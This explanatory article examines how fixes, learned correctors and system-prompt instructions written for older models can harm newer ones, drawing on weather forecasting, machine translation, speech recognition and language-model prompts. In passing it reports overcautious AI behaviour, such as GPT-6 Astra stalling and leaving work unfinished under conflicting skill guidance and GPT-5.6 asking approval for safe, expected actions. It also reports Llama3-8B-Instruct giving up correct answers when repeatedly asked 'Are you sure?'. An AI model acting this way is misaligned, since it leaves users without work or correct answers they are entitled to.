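The break-even defect rate is useful after an update only if the patch's catch rate and false-alarm rate are still about the same. Each rate has two parts, which *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) measures separately. The patch must flag a wrong answer and then produce a right one to repair it, while it does harm only if it flags a right answer and then makes it wrong. If a checker flags 10% of right answers but only one in five of those rewrites goes wrong, the false-alarm rate f is 2% rather than 10%.

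In that study, whenever the patch flagged a claim, it supplied the correct value from a reference source. The rewrite then succeeded 80% to 97% of the time, but the checker flagged 19% to 94% of errors, so detection was the main limit. Without the reference value, flagging more errors would not help much, because a model that never learned an obscure fact cannot produce it when asked again.

A better model's remaining errors may also be harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model, and suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors. If the catch rate in the earlier example fell from 90% to 55%, the break-even defect rate would rise from 2.2% to 3.5%, so the patch would become harmful sooner than its old test results implied. But the three models come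 from different developers and differ in much more than strength, so the finding is weak evidence about successive versions of one model.

A correction's effect also depends on the mix of tasks. Reitich used average rates for all the arithmetic problems to predict accuracy at a single level of complexity, and the predictions were off by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 3.8 when each level had its own rates. On the original mix, the two methods did about equally well because the errors at different levels largely cancelled out. A team that measures a patch on one set of users may therefore misjudge its effect on another, even if the model stays the same.

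When a system applies the same correction repeatedly and the rates stay constant, its accuracy moves towards r / (r + f), wherever it starts. With the rates in the first example, this limit is 97.8%, so one round raises an accuracy of 90% to 97.2% but lowers an accuracy of 99% to 97.9%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives a limit of this type. In one of its examples, Llama3-8B-Instruct started above the limit on school mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell towards it when researchers repeatedly asked "Are you sure?"

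### Why a perfect enforcing patch cannot overshoot

If every correct answer already meets the condition that an enforcing patch imposes, the patch never changes a correct answer and so has no false alarms. Its benefit is then p·r·V, which falls to zero as the defect disappears but never becomes negative.

The same is true of numerical errors if the patch also makes the smallest change that meets the condition. A delivery cannot take less than no time, so the company could replace every negative prediction with zero. If the model predicts −5 minutes and the delivery takes 12, the patch reduces the error from 17 minutes to 12. More generally, if the true value t lies within the permitted range, moving a prediction x to the nearest permitted value can't take it further from t:

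|E(x) − t| ≤ |x − t|

A poorly chosen condition removes this guarantee, as with the two-star filter. If the company capped all predictions at 60 minutes because the old model sometimes predicted 600 by mistake, the cap would turn a better model's correct prediction of 90 minutes into a 30-minute error.

Even a perfect enforcing patch costs money to run. If checking an answer costs C, the net benefit per answer is p·r·V − C, where p is the defect rate, r is the catch rate and V is the value of a repair. The patch therefore loses money when the defect rate is below C / (r·V). With a one-cent check, a repair worth a dollar and a catch rate of 90%, that threshold is about 1.1%. A silent repair can also hide a new problem. If an update made the model predict negative times far more often, the company would see only more zeros.

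### Corrections that a model learns

In the delivery example, an engineer chose a single number, 10 minutes. A team can also train a second model to predict and correct the errors of the first. Sculley and colleagues warned about this arrangement in 2015, calling it "correction cascades". A team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one, so it trains a small model to adjust the first model's output. Another team then trains a further correction on the adjusted output.

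For example, suppose developers built the delivery model for cities, and its predictions for the countryside are 10 minutes too short. A corrector has learned to add 10 minutes. The developers now have a new version that removes this error and reduces the scatter from 8 minutes to 5. The table shows the mean squared error for countryside deliveries.

| | With corrector | Without corrector |
|---|---|---|
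| Old model | 64 | 164 |
| New model | 125 | 25 |

The new model without the corrector is by far the best combination. But the company currently uses the old model with the corrector, and changing either part alone makes the predictions worse. If one team owns the model and another owns the corrector, each has a good reason to reject its own change. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock. In a longer cascade, more teams have to make their changes at the same time.

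They suggest two ways to avoid the problem. Developers can train the first model to handle both cases by giving it information that distinguishes them, such as whether an address is in the countryside, or they can accept the cost of a separate model for the second problem.

Another option is to retrain the corrector whenever the model changes. In the example, the corrector would learn to add nothing. Retraining requires the model's developers to know that the corrector exists, and Sculley and colleagues warn that other systems often use a model's output without telling its owners.

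### Improvements that survive retraining as losses

Even retraining everything downstream does not guarantee that an upstream fix will help. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a self-defeating improvement as an update that makes an upstream model better on its own test but makes at least one downstream model worse, even after engineers retrain the downstream model on the new output. The engineers retrain it with the same method as before, so the loss is not due to an outdated correction.

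To explain how this can happen, they divide the downstream model's excess error into three parts. In slightly simplified notation:

L(w) − L(w\*) = [L(w†) − L(w\*)] + [L(h) − L(w†)] + [L(w) − L(h)]

L is the expected error on the downstream task. w is the trained downstream model, and w\* is the best solution anyone could build from the original data. w† is the best possible use of the upstream model's output, and h is the best that a downstream model of the chosen type could do with that output. Each bracketed term can grow when the upstream model improves.

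| Part | What it measures | How an upstream improvement can increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream error, L(w†) − L(w\*) | Useful information missing from the upstream output | A model gets better at telling cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike, which hurts a downstream model that identifies breeds |
| Approximation error, L(h) − L(w†) | Limits of the chosen type of downstream model | The better output needs a curved boundary between two classes, but the downstream model can draw only straight ones |
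| Estimation error, L(w) − L(h) | Too little training data, or imperfect training | The better output needs a more complex boundary, which the downstream model can't learn from a few examples |

A downstream model that combines two upstream models can also lose useful independent information when one of them improves by becoming more like the other.

Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a system for self-driving cars. The upstream model compares images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates disparity, which is how far each object shifts between the images. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones, so the system can calculate depth by dividing a constant by the disparity. Downstream models then use the resulting three-dimensional picture to find cars and pedestrians.

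The researchers trained one version of the upstream model to minimise errors in depth and another to minimise errors in disparity. The average disparity error was 1.28 for the first version and 1.21 for the second. They then trained two types of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on the output of each version. The scores are average precision out of 100, which rewards finding the right objects and penalises false detections. The last column shows the detectors' scores with perfect disparities.

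| Detector | First version | Second version | Perfect disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Perfect disparities would have helped every detector greatly, but partly improving the disparities made three of the four worse. The drops for cars are only about one point and could partly reflect chance differences between training runs, but the drop of nearly seven points for pedestrians is harder to attribute to chance.

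The second version probably did worse on cars because it improved only at close range. Its disparity error was lower for objects within 20 metres but higher beyond that, and most cars in the test were relatively far away. Errors at a distance also matter more, because the same disparity error causes about four times as much depth error at 40 metres as at 20. The second version therefore did better on the upstream test but was worse at what the car detectors needed. The first version might well have done better on a test of depth.

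This does not explain the losses on pedestrians, since the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the second version was more accurate. But the detectors had trained on pedestrians at all distances, and Wu and colleagues suspected that the noisier pictures of distant pedestrians had made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, scores were higher with the second version than with the first, rising from 30.53 to 34.20 for Point-RCNN and from 44.10 to 46.14 for Frustum PointNet.

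This was the best result of all for Frustum PointNet. Point-RCNN scored 34.20, still slightly below its 34.42 with the first version and the full training data. Changing the training data made the upstream improvement beneficial, but for Point-RCNN the gain only made up for the loss from the smaller data set.

### Systems made of several language models

More recent research has found similar effects with language models. In *Compositional RL*, Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.6 27B to answer questions better on its own, then used it in systems with three larger models. On a multiple-choice test in 20 languages, one training method raised Qwen's own score by 6.2 points but lowered the score of one such system by 3.6 points.

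This was the exception, since the same method improved the system's score in 21 of 24 combinations of task and system. Another method that also trained the model alone improved it in 19. On mathematics olympiad problems that the model had not trained on, the two methods lowered the system's score by 25 and 20 points, respectively. The researchers did not retrain the other three models, so these losses are less surprising than those in the driving experiment. When they instead rewarded Qwen for the whole system's final answer, the system improved in all 24 combinations.

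Feng and colleagues also measured each model's contribution to a group by removing it and comparing the system's scores. In 12 of 15 settings, this contribution had no statistically significant relationship to how well the model did alone. A team that replaces one model in a system with a stronger one therefore can't rely on published test scores to predict the result.

Patches within such systems can interfere with each other. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with every combination of five optional components on questions that require several facts. Tool use was by far the most valuable component. Over ten runs, the model's average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components.

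Whether a correction helps can also depend on where it is applied. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) split solving mathematics problems into four stages and studied what was lost when later stages could not see the original problem. They tried to repair a single faulty handover by showing the problem again to either the stage before it or the stage after it. Showing it to the stage after worked better for all seven models. On one of the two sets of problems, showing it to the stage before was worse than no repair for all seven.

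Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, found that the step that causes the most failures can be the wrong one to patch. They studied an online shop's customer-service system, in which a language model rewrites the customer's request, makes a plan, chooses a tool and writes a reply. Choosing the tool caused the most failures. They added five examples of mistakes, each with the correct answer, to the prompt for one step at a time. Another model then scored how badly the system failed. This score averaged about 1.9 when the system's first action was right and 4.7 when it was wrong. The table shows how the examples changed the score, so positive numbers are worse.

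| Model | Examples for choosing the tool | Examples for rewriting the request |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | +0.243 | −0.191 |
| Qwen3-32b | +0.683 | −0.659 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.013 | −0.402 |

The difference between the two columns was statistically significant for the first two models. Yoon and Kim suggest that each step adapts to the usual errors of the step before it, so correcting an error disrupts the later steps. If so, the system would contain a kind of correction cascade that nobody designed.

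But another of their results counts against this explanation. When they replaced the chosen tool with the correct one, gpt-4o-mini's failure score fell by 2.0, far more than with any set of examples. That should not happen if the last step relied on wrong choices. It seems more likely that the examples led the model to choose worse tools. All five showed serious mistakes in choosing a tool, and with them gpt-4o-mini picked a different tool in about 10% of cases, where some of its original choices may have been right. If so, the examples did harm in the same way as a filter with too many false alarms.

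The patch that did the most harm, the one for Qwen3-32b, used examples drawn from gpt-4o-mini's mistakes, so it targeted another model's defects. This mismatch can't fully explain the harm, because borrowed examples for rewriting the request appeared to help Qwen3-32b more than either of the other models.

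## What happened to learned corrections in weather forecasting, translation and speech recognition?

The company in the delivery example worked out its correction from past errors. Weather services have done the same on a large scale since the 1970s, while repeatedly upgrading the models they correct. Developers of translation and speech recognition systems have used trained correctors too.

### Weather forecasts

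A conventional forecast model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how wind, temperature and moisture will change. It often makes the same errors repeatedly at a given place. If a town lies in a valley too narrow for the grid to represent, the model may get the town's cold nights wrong in the same way every winter.

The standard remedy is model output statistics (MOS), which Glahn and Lowry defined in 1972. It finds a statistical relationship between what forecasters want to predict and the variables that the model forecasts, according to *What is MOS?* from NOAA, the US government's weather and ocean agency. According to Dallavalle (2020), the first MOS product for the whole contiguous United States gave the probability of rain or snow, and in January 1972 it replaced one that forecasters had made by judgement.

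The simplest MOS equation for temperature is:

corrected temperature = α + β × forecast temperature

In Demaeyer and Vannitsem (2019), in *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing*, the two numbers are chosen to give the corrected forecasts the same average and the same spread as the observations:

β = (spread of observations) / (spread of forecasts)

α = (average observation) − β × (average forecast)

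Suppose forecasts and observations both average 10°C, but the forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and the observations 8. Then β is 0.8 and α is 2. A forecast of 20°C becomes 18°C, and a forecast of 0°C becomes 2°C.

Suppose an upgrade gives the model the right spread. Its forecasts no longer need correcting, so α should be 0 and β should be 1. If the weather service keeps the old equation, it changes a correct forecast of 18°C to 16.4°C and one of 2°C to 3.6°C. The old equation is a compensating patch that leaves a forecast of 10°C unchanged and adds the largest errors on the hottest and coldest days.

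Canada's weather service faced this problem in September 2001, when it gave its regional model a new method for calculating heat and moisture at the land surface. The service had designed its MOS equations to be easy to update, and it recalculated them about once a week. It had run the new model alongside the old one for six weeks before the switch, so the first equations drew on about 35 cases from the new model and several hundred from the old. The service gave forecasts from the new model more weight and phased out the old cases as the number of new ones approached 300, roughly what a stable equation needs.

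Over the next three weeks, at about 220 weather stations, the new model's temperatures were too cold on average and the corrected temperatures were slightly too warm. The equations overcorrected because they still mostly reflected the old model, whose errors over the day had been larger. They still left a smaller error than they removed, which is consistent with the half-defect rule. However, the equations already included some data from the new model, so this did not test an unchanged correction.

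Demaeyer and Vannitsem used a simplified simulation of the atmosphere to test a correction that was left unchanged after the forecast model improved. One simulation stood in for reality. The forecast model was identical except that the friction between its two layers of air was 0.12 instead of 0.10. They fitted a correction to this model's forecasts and then changed the friction to 0.11, which halved the model's error. In a second experiment, they halved an error in the rate at which the atmosphere cools.

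A correction fitted to the new model improved its forecasts for the first four or five days. Demaeyer and Vannitsem write that the old correction "completely fails" on the new model, even though the change was small. The old correction had become redundant at best, which is roughly what the half-defect rule predicts if halving the error in the friction also halved the average error in the forecasts.

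### Three ways to update a weather correction

The Canadian method mixes old and new data, so it works from the first day but overcorrects for a while. Forecasters can instead run the new model on past dates, for which the weather is already known, and fit a new equation to the results of these "reforecasts". The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the US National Weather Service each produce hundreds of reforecasts every week, according to Demaeyer and Vannitsem. Reforecasts take a lot of computing and storage, but they cover rare weather that may not occur in the first few weeks after an upgrade.

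Demaeyer and Vannitsem proposed a third method, which is to calculate how the old correction should change. If forecasters know exactly what an upgrade alters, they can estimate how it will shift the average and spread of the forecasts without running the new model at all. For the simplest case they study, the new slope is approximately:

β(new) = β(old) / (1 − κd)

Here d is the old model's excess spread as a share of its total spread, and κ is the share of that excess that the upgrade removes. In the temperature example, d = 2/10 = 0.2. If the upgrade removes the whole excess, κ = 1 and the new slope is 0.8/0.8 = 1, so the forecasts need no stretching or shrinking. If it removes half, κ = 0.5 and the new slope is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.

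In the simplified atmosphere, the adjusted correction did almost as well as a newly fitted one for four days. After that, the calculation became unreliable, but by then even the fitted correction had stopped helping. But 20 forecasts from the new model were enough to fit a good correction directly, and Demaeyer and Vannitsem concede that their method "cannot really compete" with reforecasting in this case. Their method also works only if the change is small and can be written as a formula.

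That last condition rules the method out for language models, because nobody can write what retraining changed as a small extra term in an equation. Reforecasting has a closer equivalent: keeping a set of old tasks with known answers and running each new model on them, with and without the patch. Weather services can also keep refitting their equations because they can check every forecast against the actual weather within days, at no extra cost. Most users of language models have no such supply of correct answers. For example, a company whose model writes letters to customers doesn't automatically receive a correct version of each letter.

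Some newer forecast models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather. They need far less computing to run than conventional models, so reforecasts are easier to produce. But a neural network may do better on dates in its training data than on future ones, and a correction fitted to the training dates would then be too small. A service would have to fit its corrections to dates outside the training data. People who test language models have the same problem with questions that were in the training data.

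Forecasters have kept using model output statistics (MOS) as forecast models have improved, but replaced its equations. *Statistical interpretation of model output using MOS* (2015), a talk from the Canadian weather service, noted that the technique was still in wide use after more than 40 years.

### Machine translation

In translation, the equivalent technique is automatic post-editing. Developers train a second program on sets of three texts: an original sentence, a translation of it by a machine translation system, and a professional's correction of that translation. The program then corrects new translations from the same system. This is useful when a team can't change the translation system itself, just as most people who build on language models can't change the model.

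The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) began a yearly competition for these correctors in 2015. *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* (2019) describes how the organisers compared every entry with a "do-nothing" system that leaves each translation unchanged. The main score, translation edit rate, is roughly the number of edits per 100 words needed to turn a text into the human-corrected version, so lower is better. In the first year, an entry from the Italian research institute FBK scored 23.2 and the do-nothing system scored 22.9.

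Both the correctors and the translations they worked on soon improved. The translation systems in the early rounds were phrase-based, which means they used statistics to assemble each translation from short sequences of words. In 2018 the competition added neural systems, which use a neural network to produce the whole sentence and make fewer errors, especially in word order. The table combines figures from *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Negri and colleagues, 2018) and *Findings of the WMT 2019 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Federmann and colleagues, 2019).

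| Year | Languages | Translation system | Edit rate if left alone | Change with best corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | English–German | Phrase-based | 24.76 | −3.24 |
| 2017 | English–German | Phrase-based | 24.48 | −4.88 |
| 2017 | German–English | Phrase-based | 15.55 | −0.26 |
| 2018 | English–German | Phrase-based | 24.24 | −6.24 |
| 2018 | English–German | Neural | 16.84 | −0.38 |
| 2019 | English–German | Neural | 16.84 | −0.78 |
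| 2019 | English–Russian | Neural | 16.16 | +0.43 |

In 2018, the best corrector reduced the edits needed by about a quarter for phrase-based translations, but by only about 2% for neural translations. Four of the ten entries for neural translations made them worse. In 2019, all four entries for English–Russian also made the translations worse.

Translation quality seems to matter more than the type of system. The phrase-based German–English translations of 2017 were already good, and correctors barely improved them either. The comparison is not exact, because those translations were of medical texts, while the others in the table concerned information technology. The 2018 contest also supplied less than half as much human-corrected training data for neural translations as for phrase-based ones, which could explain part of the difference.

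Results from one Microsoft and University of Edinburgh team show where the benefit went. The percentages are calculated from counts by Chatterjee and colleagues and cover every sentence in each test, including those the corrector did not change.

| Translations corrected | Sentences improved | Sentences made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 56% | 17% |
| Neural | 15% | 10% |

The share of sentences that improved fell by almost three-quarters, while the share that got worse fell by only about a third, as the break-even calculation predicts. A quarter of the neural translations needed no edits, compared with 15% of the phrase-based ones. In the English–Russian test, which consisted largely of short texts such as menu commands, 61% needed none.

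This team had won the phrase-based contest by a wide margin but doubted that the technique had a future. Its paper, *MS-UEdin Submission to the WMT2018 APE Shared Task* (2018), suggested that no entry would have beaten the neural translation system if the organisers had put as much effort into it as the entrants had put into their correctors. The team also reported spending little time on the neural contest, so its results there may understate what was possible.

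Results on the same English–German test were somewhat better the next year, and four teams beat the 2018 winner. Several had tried to make their correctors more cautious. FBK's program first estimated whether a translation needed no, light or heavy editing. A team from the translation company Unbabel penalised its corrector for departing from the existing text. On average, entries worsened 35% of the sentences they changed, down from 48% the year before.

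Changing few sentences was not enough to prevent harm when the original translations were even better. FBK's main entry lowered the edit rate by 0.47 points for English–German but raised it by 3.18 points for English–Russian. It changed only 14% of the Russian sentences, making 67 worse and 49 better.

In every round from 2015 to 2019, the organisers supplied human corrections of translations from the same system that the entrants had to correct, an advantage that a leftover patch lacks. The competition therefore measured what happens when developers retrain a corrector for a better base model. The retrained correctors usually improved translations by less than before, and sometimes made them worse. Nobody ran a corrector for phrase-based translations unchanged on neural ones, but it would presumably have done worse than a retrained one.

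In 2018, a team from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence entered a single corrector trained for both phrase-based and neural translations, with a label to tell it which kind it was receiving. Its main entry made no significant difference to the phrase-based translations, but it raised the edit rate of the neural ones by two points, improving 50 sentences and making 342 worse. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that it moved too many words around. Word order is a typical weakness of phrase-based systems, so the corrector may have carried over corrections learned from phrase-based translations to neural ones. But it was also the weakest entry on phrase-based text, so a general flaw in the program is just as likely.

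### Correcting translations by language models

The competition's 2025 round was the first in which language models had produced most of the translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes six entries from three teams, tested on 6,000 translations from English into six languages. All the entrants used language models to correct the translations, and they received an estimate of each translation's quality. The table shows the change in COMET, a quality score computed by another neural network. Most translations here scored between 0.6 and 0.9, and a positive change is an improvement.

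| Entry | Icelandic | Russian | Average of six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurreyPAI 1 | +0.037 | +0.020 | +0.020 |
| Phrase 1 | +0.032 | −0.004 | +0.003 |
| Phrase 3 | +0.027 | −0.019 | −0.006 |
| Pacifico | +0.019 | −0.016 | −0.006 |
| Phrase 2 | +0.025 | −0.024 | −0.010 |
| SurreyPAI 2 | −0.010 | −0.008 | −0.011 |

Only two of the six entries improved the translations on average. The winner used the quality estimate to choose one of six language models, which then translated the text again instead of correcting the existing translation. This is closer to replacing the base model than to patching it. The organisers also retranslated everything with Google's Gemma 3, and the average score did not change, so retranslating was not enough by itself. The winner's gain is uncertain because, by another measure, its wording moved slightly further from that of human translators.

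Phrase 3, which was instructed to correct only errors, improved translations in Icelandic but worsened them in Russian. Lavie and colleagues found that, as in earlier rounds, correctors generally gained more where the original translations were weaker.

Lavie and colleagues see a cycle in these results. Neural correctors could improve phrase-based translations but at first struggled to improve neural ones. In 2024, correctors based on language models improved neural translations, even for less common languages, but they now struggle to improve translations by other language models. The gain seems to depend on how much better the corrector is than the system it corrects, so a corrector that stays the same will lose its advantage as that system improves.

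Of the cases here, this one is most like patching a language model, because a second request to review and rewrite an answer is a common step in a harness. The entrants mostly relied on prompts rather than training a corrector on one system's errors, so they avoided the problem of an outdated correction. Most of them still made the translations worse.

The 2026 competition dropped the correction task. In one of the new tasks that WMT (2026) lists, programs must identify translations that contain no errors and can be released without further human work. The organisers do not present it as a replacement, but it addresses the failure to recognise good translations and leave them alone, which had erased the gains of so many correctors.

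### Speech recognition

A speech recogniser turns a recording into text. Its usual score is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Developers can train a corrector on the recogniser's transcripts paired with the correct wording. If the recogniser often writes "ate" when people say "eight", the corrector can learn to fix that error.

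Replacing the recogniser can affect such a corrector because the new recogniser may make fewer errors, different errors, or both. The invented figures below assume 1,000 spoken words and one wrong word per error. The corrector always wrongly changes 1% of the correct words. It fixes 40% of errors of the kinds it was trained on, but only 20% if the new recogniser's errors are different.

| | Old recogniser | Better recogniser, same kinds of error | Better recogniser, different errors |
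|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before correction | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Errors repaired | 40 | 12 | 6 |
| Correct words spoiled | 9 | about 10 | about 10 |
| Word error rate without corrector | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Word error rate with corrector | 6.9% | 2.8% | 3.4% |

The corrector still helps a little when the new recogniser makes fewer errors of the same kind, but it makes the transcripts worse if the errors also change. Retraining the corrector on the new recogniser's transcripts could restore the higher repair rate, but not the large gain, because only 30 errors are left to repair.

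A speech corrector that reads only the transcript also has less information than a translation corrector, which can compare the translation with the original sentence. Without the recording, it has to judge which wording is more plausible, so it may wrongly change unusual names. Suppose a caller's name is "Jon Smyth" and the old recogniser always writes "John Smith". The corrector can do no damage, because the name is already wrong. If a better recogniser gets the spelling right from the customer's record, a corrector that favours common names may change it back to "John Smith".

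The 2025 translation results hint at how hard such errors are to repair. Some of the texts came from automatic transcripts of videos, which nobody had corrected before translation, and only the winning entry clearly improved their translations. If the recogniser had misheard a word, a translation could be faithful to the transcript and still be wrong, and a corrector without the recording would have little reason to change it. But Lavie and colleagues did not measure word error rates or compare recognisers, so their results don't show how a speech corrector fares after an upgrade. Testing that would require the usual four scores, measured as word error rates.

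A text-only speech corrector resembles an output filter that receives a language model's answer but not the request. Both have to infer faults from the text alone, and both can treat an unusual but correct answer as an error. The main difference is that a transcript has essentially one correct wording, so the errors a corrector introduces are easy to count, whereas a language model can answer most requests well in many ways.

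## Do instructions written for an older language model make a newer one worse?

Developers often correct a language model's mistakes by adding lines to its system prompt, the instructions that a product sends to the model with every request. The model then receives those lines even when it would not have made the mistakes. For example, models used to miscount the letter R in "strawberry", and Anthropic's system prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet included short fixes for such mistakes. Anthropic removed them for Claude 4, which answered the strawberry question correctly without them. A line about counting letters can do little damage, because it matters only when somebody asks for a count.

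Broader instructions carry more risk. In an interview that Willison (2026) published as *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Cat Wu of Anthropic described reviewing Claude Code's system prompt and finding statements that were true only 90% of the time. Suppose an older model failed on 40 of every 100 requests without such a rule, and with it failed only on the 10 where the rule was wrong, so the rule prevented 30 failures. If a newer model fails on only five requests without the rule but still follows it, it will fail on the same 10, so the rule now adds five failures.

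### Instructions that duplicate a model's own habits

Cursor, a code editor built around language models, used to tell the model to "Be THOROUGH when gathering information" and to get "the FULL picture" before replying. OpenAI reports in its prompting guide for GPT-5 that this had worked well with older models, which needed instructions to be thorough. GPT-5 gathered plenty of information by default, and on smaller tasks the instruction often made it search repeatedly when its existing knowledge would have been enough.

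Cursor's developers softened the wording. In the new version, they tell the model to look for more information if it has made an edit but is not confident that the edit does the whole job. The old line was a compensating patch because it pushed the model to search more, however much it would have searched anyway. The new line makes extra searching depend on the model's confidence, so it works somewhat like the gate that Murty and colleagues built.

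This is the clearest account of a prompt line that helped older models and hindered a newer one. But OpenAI gives no scores, and it had an interest in presenting GPT-5 as needing less prompting. It also compares a strong instruction with a weaker one rather than with no instruction. OpenAI describes the harm mostly as wasted searching and does not say that Cursor's finished code got worse.

Anthropic describes a similar duplication in Claude Opus 5, which checks its own work without being told to. Many prompts for earlier models contain lines such as "double-check your answer" or "use a subagent to verify" (a subagent is a second copy of the model that works on part of a task). Anthropic says these lines make Opus 5 check too much. It recommends deleting them, which saves tokens (the word fragments developers use to measure and bill a model's work) "with no loss in quality".

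That would make the lines redundant rather than harmful. But while an ordinary redundant line only adds a few tokens for the model to read, an instruction to check everything twice can lengthen every task. Anthropic published none of the four scores behind this advice.

The Claude Code team had the same problem with its own prompt, which told the model to always verify changes to a program's user interface. Wu pointed out that someone who needs a quick change to one piece of text may not want the model to verify it. The team rewrote the line to ask the model to run the program after larger changes, but Wu doubted the new version too, because it doesn't define a large change.

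Requests to verify are still useful on some new models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends telling the model which tests to run after it changes a program. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, tended to run broader tests than small changes required, so OpenAI offered wording to restrain it. For the next version, *Using GPT-6.2* again recommends asking the model to check that it has finished everything the user requested. A team can't assume that a line Anthropic calls wasteful on Opus 5 is also wasteful on another company's model, or on the next model from the same company.

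### Instructions that a newer model follows more closely

An instruction can also have too strong an effect because a newer model follows it more fully. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as reading prompts literally and thoroughly. Older prompts often rely on words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER", perhaps because milder wording had failed. OpenAI now advises keeping these words for rules without exceptions, such as safety rules. It warns that old instructions about how to do a task can add noise, narrow the approaches GPT-5.5 considers, or make its answers mechanical. It gives no measurements of these effects.

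In the delivery example, the company subtracted exactly 10 minutes no matter which model it used. The effect of an instruction in a prompt is less predictable, because it depends on how fully the model follows it. Suppose a company finds its model's answers too long and, after trial and error, settles on an instruction that asks for 200 fewer words. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Length without the instruction | Words cut | Length with the instruction |
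|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, complies halfway | 100 words too long | 100 | Correct |
| New model with the same habit, complies fully | 100 words too long | 200 | 100 words too short |
| New model with a milder habit, complies fully | 40 words too long | 200 | 160 words too short |

In the second row, the defect is as large as before, but the instruction is no longer useful. The half-defect rule therefore overestimates the value of a prompt patch when the new model follows instructions more closely.

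In code review, for example, a team whose old model reported too many imaginary bugs might have told it to "be conservative" or to report only serious problems. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 may take that instruction literally and report fewer problems, although most of the additional problems it finds are real. The company recommends asking for every problem and filtering the list in a separate step. It does not say how many real bugs the old wording hides.

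A model's habits can also reverse between versions, and a patch that compensated for the old defect always does harm once the model has the opposite defect. The table summarises how OpenAI describes the default behaviour of three of its models in *Using GPT-5.6*, *Using GPT-6* and the GPT-6.2 guide.

| Model | Length of answers | Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | More concise than GPT-5.5 | Proactive and persistent |
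| GPT-6 Astra | Detailed, with lists and tables | More likely to stop and ask a question |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | More concise than earlier models | May propose a next step and wait |

OpenAI warns that "Be concise" can make GPT-5.6's answers too brief, but recommends keeping the line where it reliably gives the right result. The line would probably be more useful on GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI suggests reconsidering it for GPT-6.2. Similarly, repeating "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe, expected actions. That tendency is already stronger in GPT-6 Astra, so keeping those lines would add to it.

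### Rules that contradict each other

Every new line in a prompt must also agree with the lines already there. A prompt with 40 rules contains 780 pairs of rules, and people who add rules one at a time, after separate complaints, are unlikely to check every pair for conflicts.

OpenAI's GPT-5 guide gives the example of an assistant that books medical appointments. It must look up the patient's profile before doing anything else, but it must also direct the patient to call 911 immediately in an emergency. According to OpenAI, such contradictions can harm GPT-5 more than other models because GPT-5 spends effort trying to reconcile the rules instead of picking one at random. OpenAI fixed this one by adding an instruction to skip the lookup in emergencies.

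Instructions can also contradict each other when they come from several places. In records of its staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The instructions came from the system prompt, the user and skills, which are guidance files that the model loads for particular kinds of task. Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but doing so took more reasoning.

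OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than its earlier models to skills and to AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding assistants. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill may make it pause and leave the work unfinished. OpenAI strongly recommends reviewing these files. It also suggests telling the model that the user's instructions take priority, and asking it to quote the relevant line whenever a skill makes it stop.

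This sensitivity makes forgotten files more of a problem. An outdated instruction in a skill may have had no effect on an old model for months, so nobody had a reason to delete it. If a new model follows it, the team will see a new fault and may blame the model. OpenAI reports no tests of how often this happens, and its advice does not distinguish outdated instructions from ones that were badly written from the start.

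### An instruction that did harm from the start

Some harmful prompt lines are not outdated fixes. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, "unless the task requires more detail". According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing found no problem, and the line went live with the new model on 16 April 2026.

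Users had been complaining about Claude Code since early March. Anthropic traced the complaints to the length limits, a lower default setting for how much the model reasons, and a bug that deleted its earlier reasoning. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the system prompt one at a time, a method called ablation. In one test, the length limits caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April.

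If the line lowered the score by 3% on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, it was already harmful before the update, and the update did not change its effect. A team that tested only Opus 4.7 could easily have concluded that the new model handled the instruction badly.

The limits were also an enforcing patch, since they left short answers alone. They failed because a word count was a poor stand-in for answer quality, much like the filter's search for the words "two stars". Anthropic mentions a drop on only one test and does not say how many others it ran, so the average harm may have been smaller than 3%.

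### How much of a prompt can developers remove?

The length limits passed weeks of testing before a broader set of tests revealed a problem with them. Anthropic also used its own coding tests to judge a later change, an 80% cut to Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, so there is reason to be cautious about that cut.

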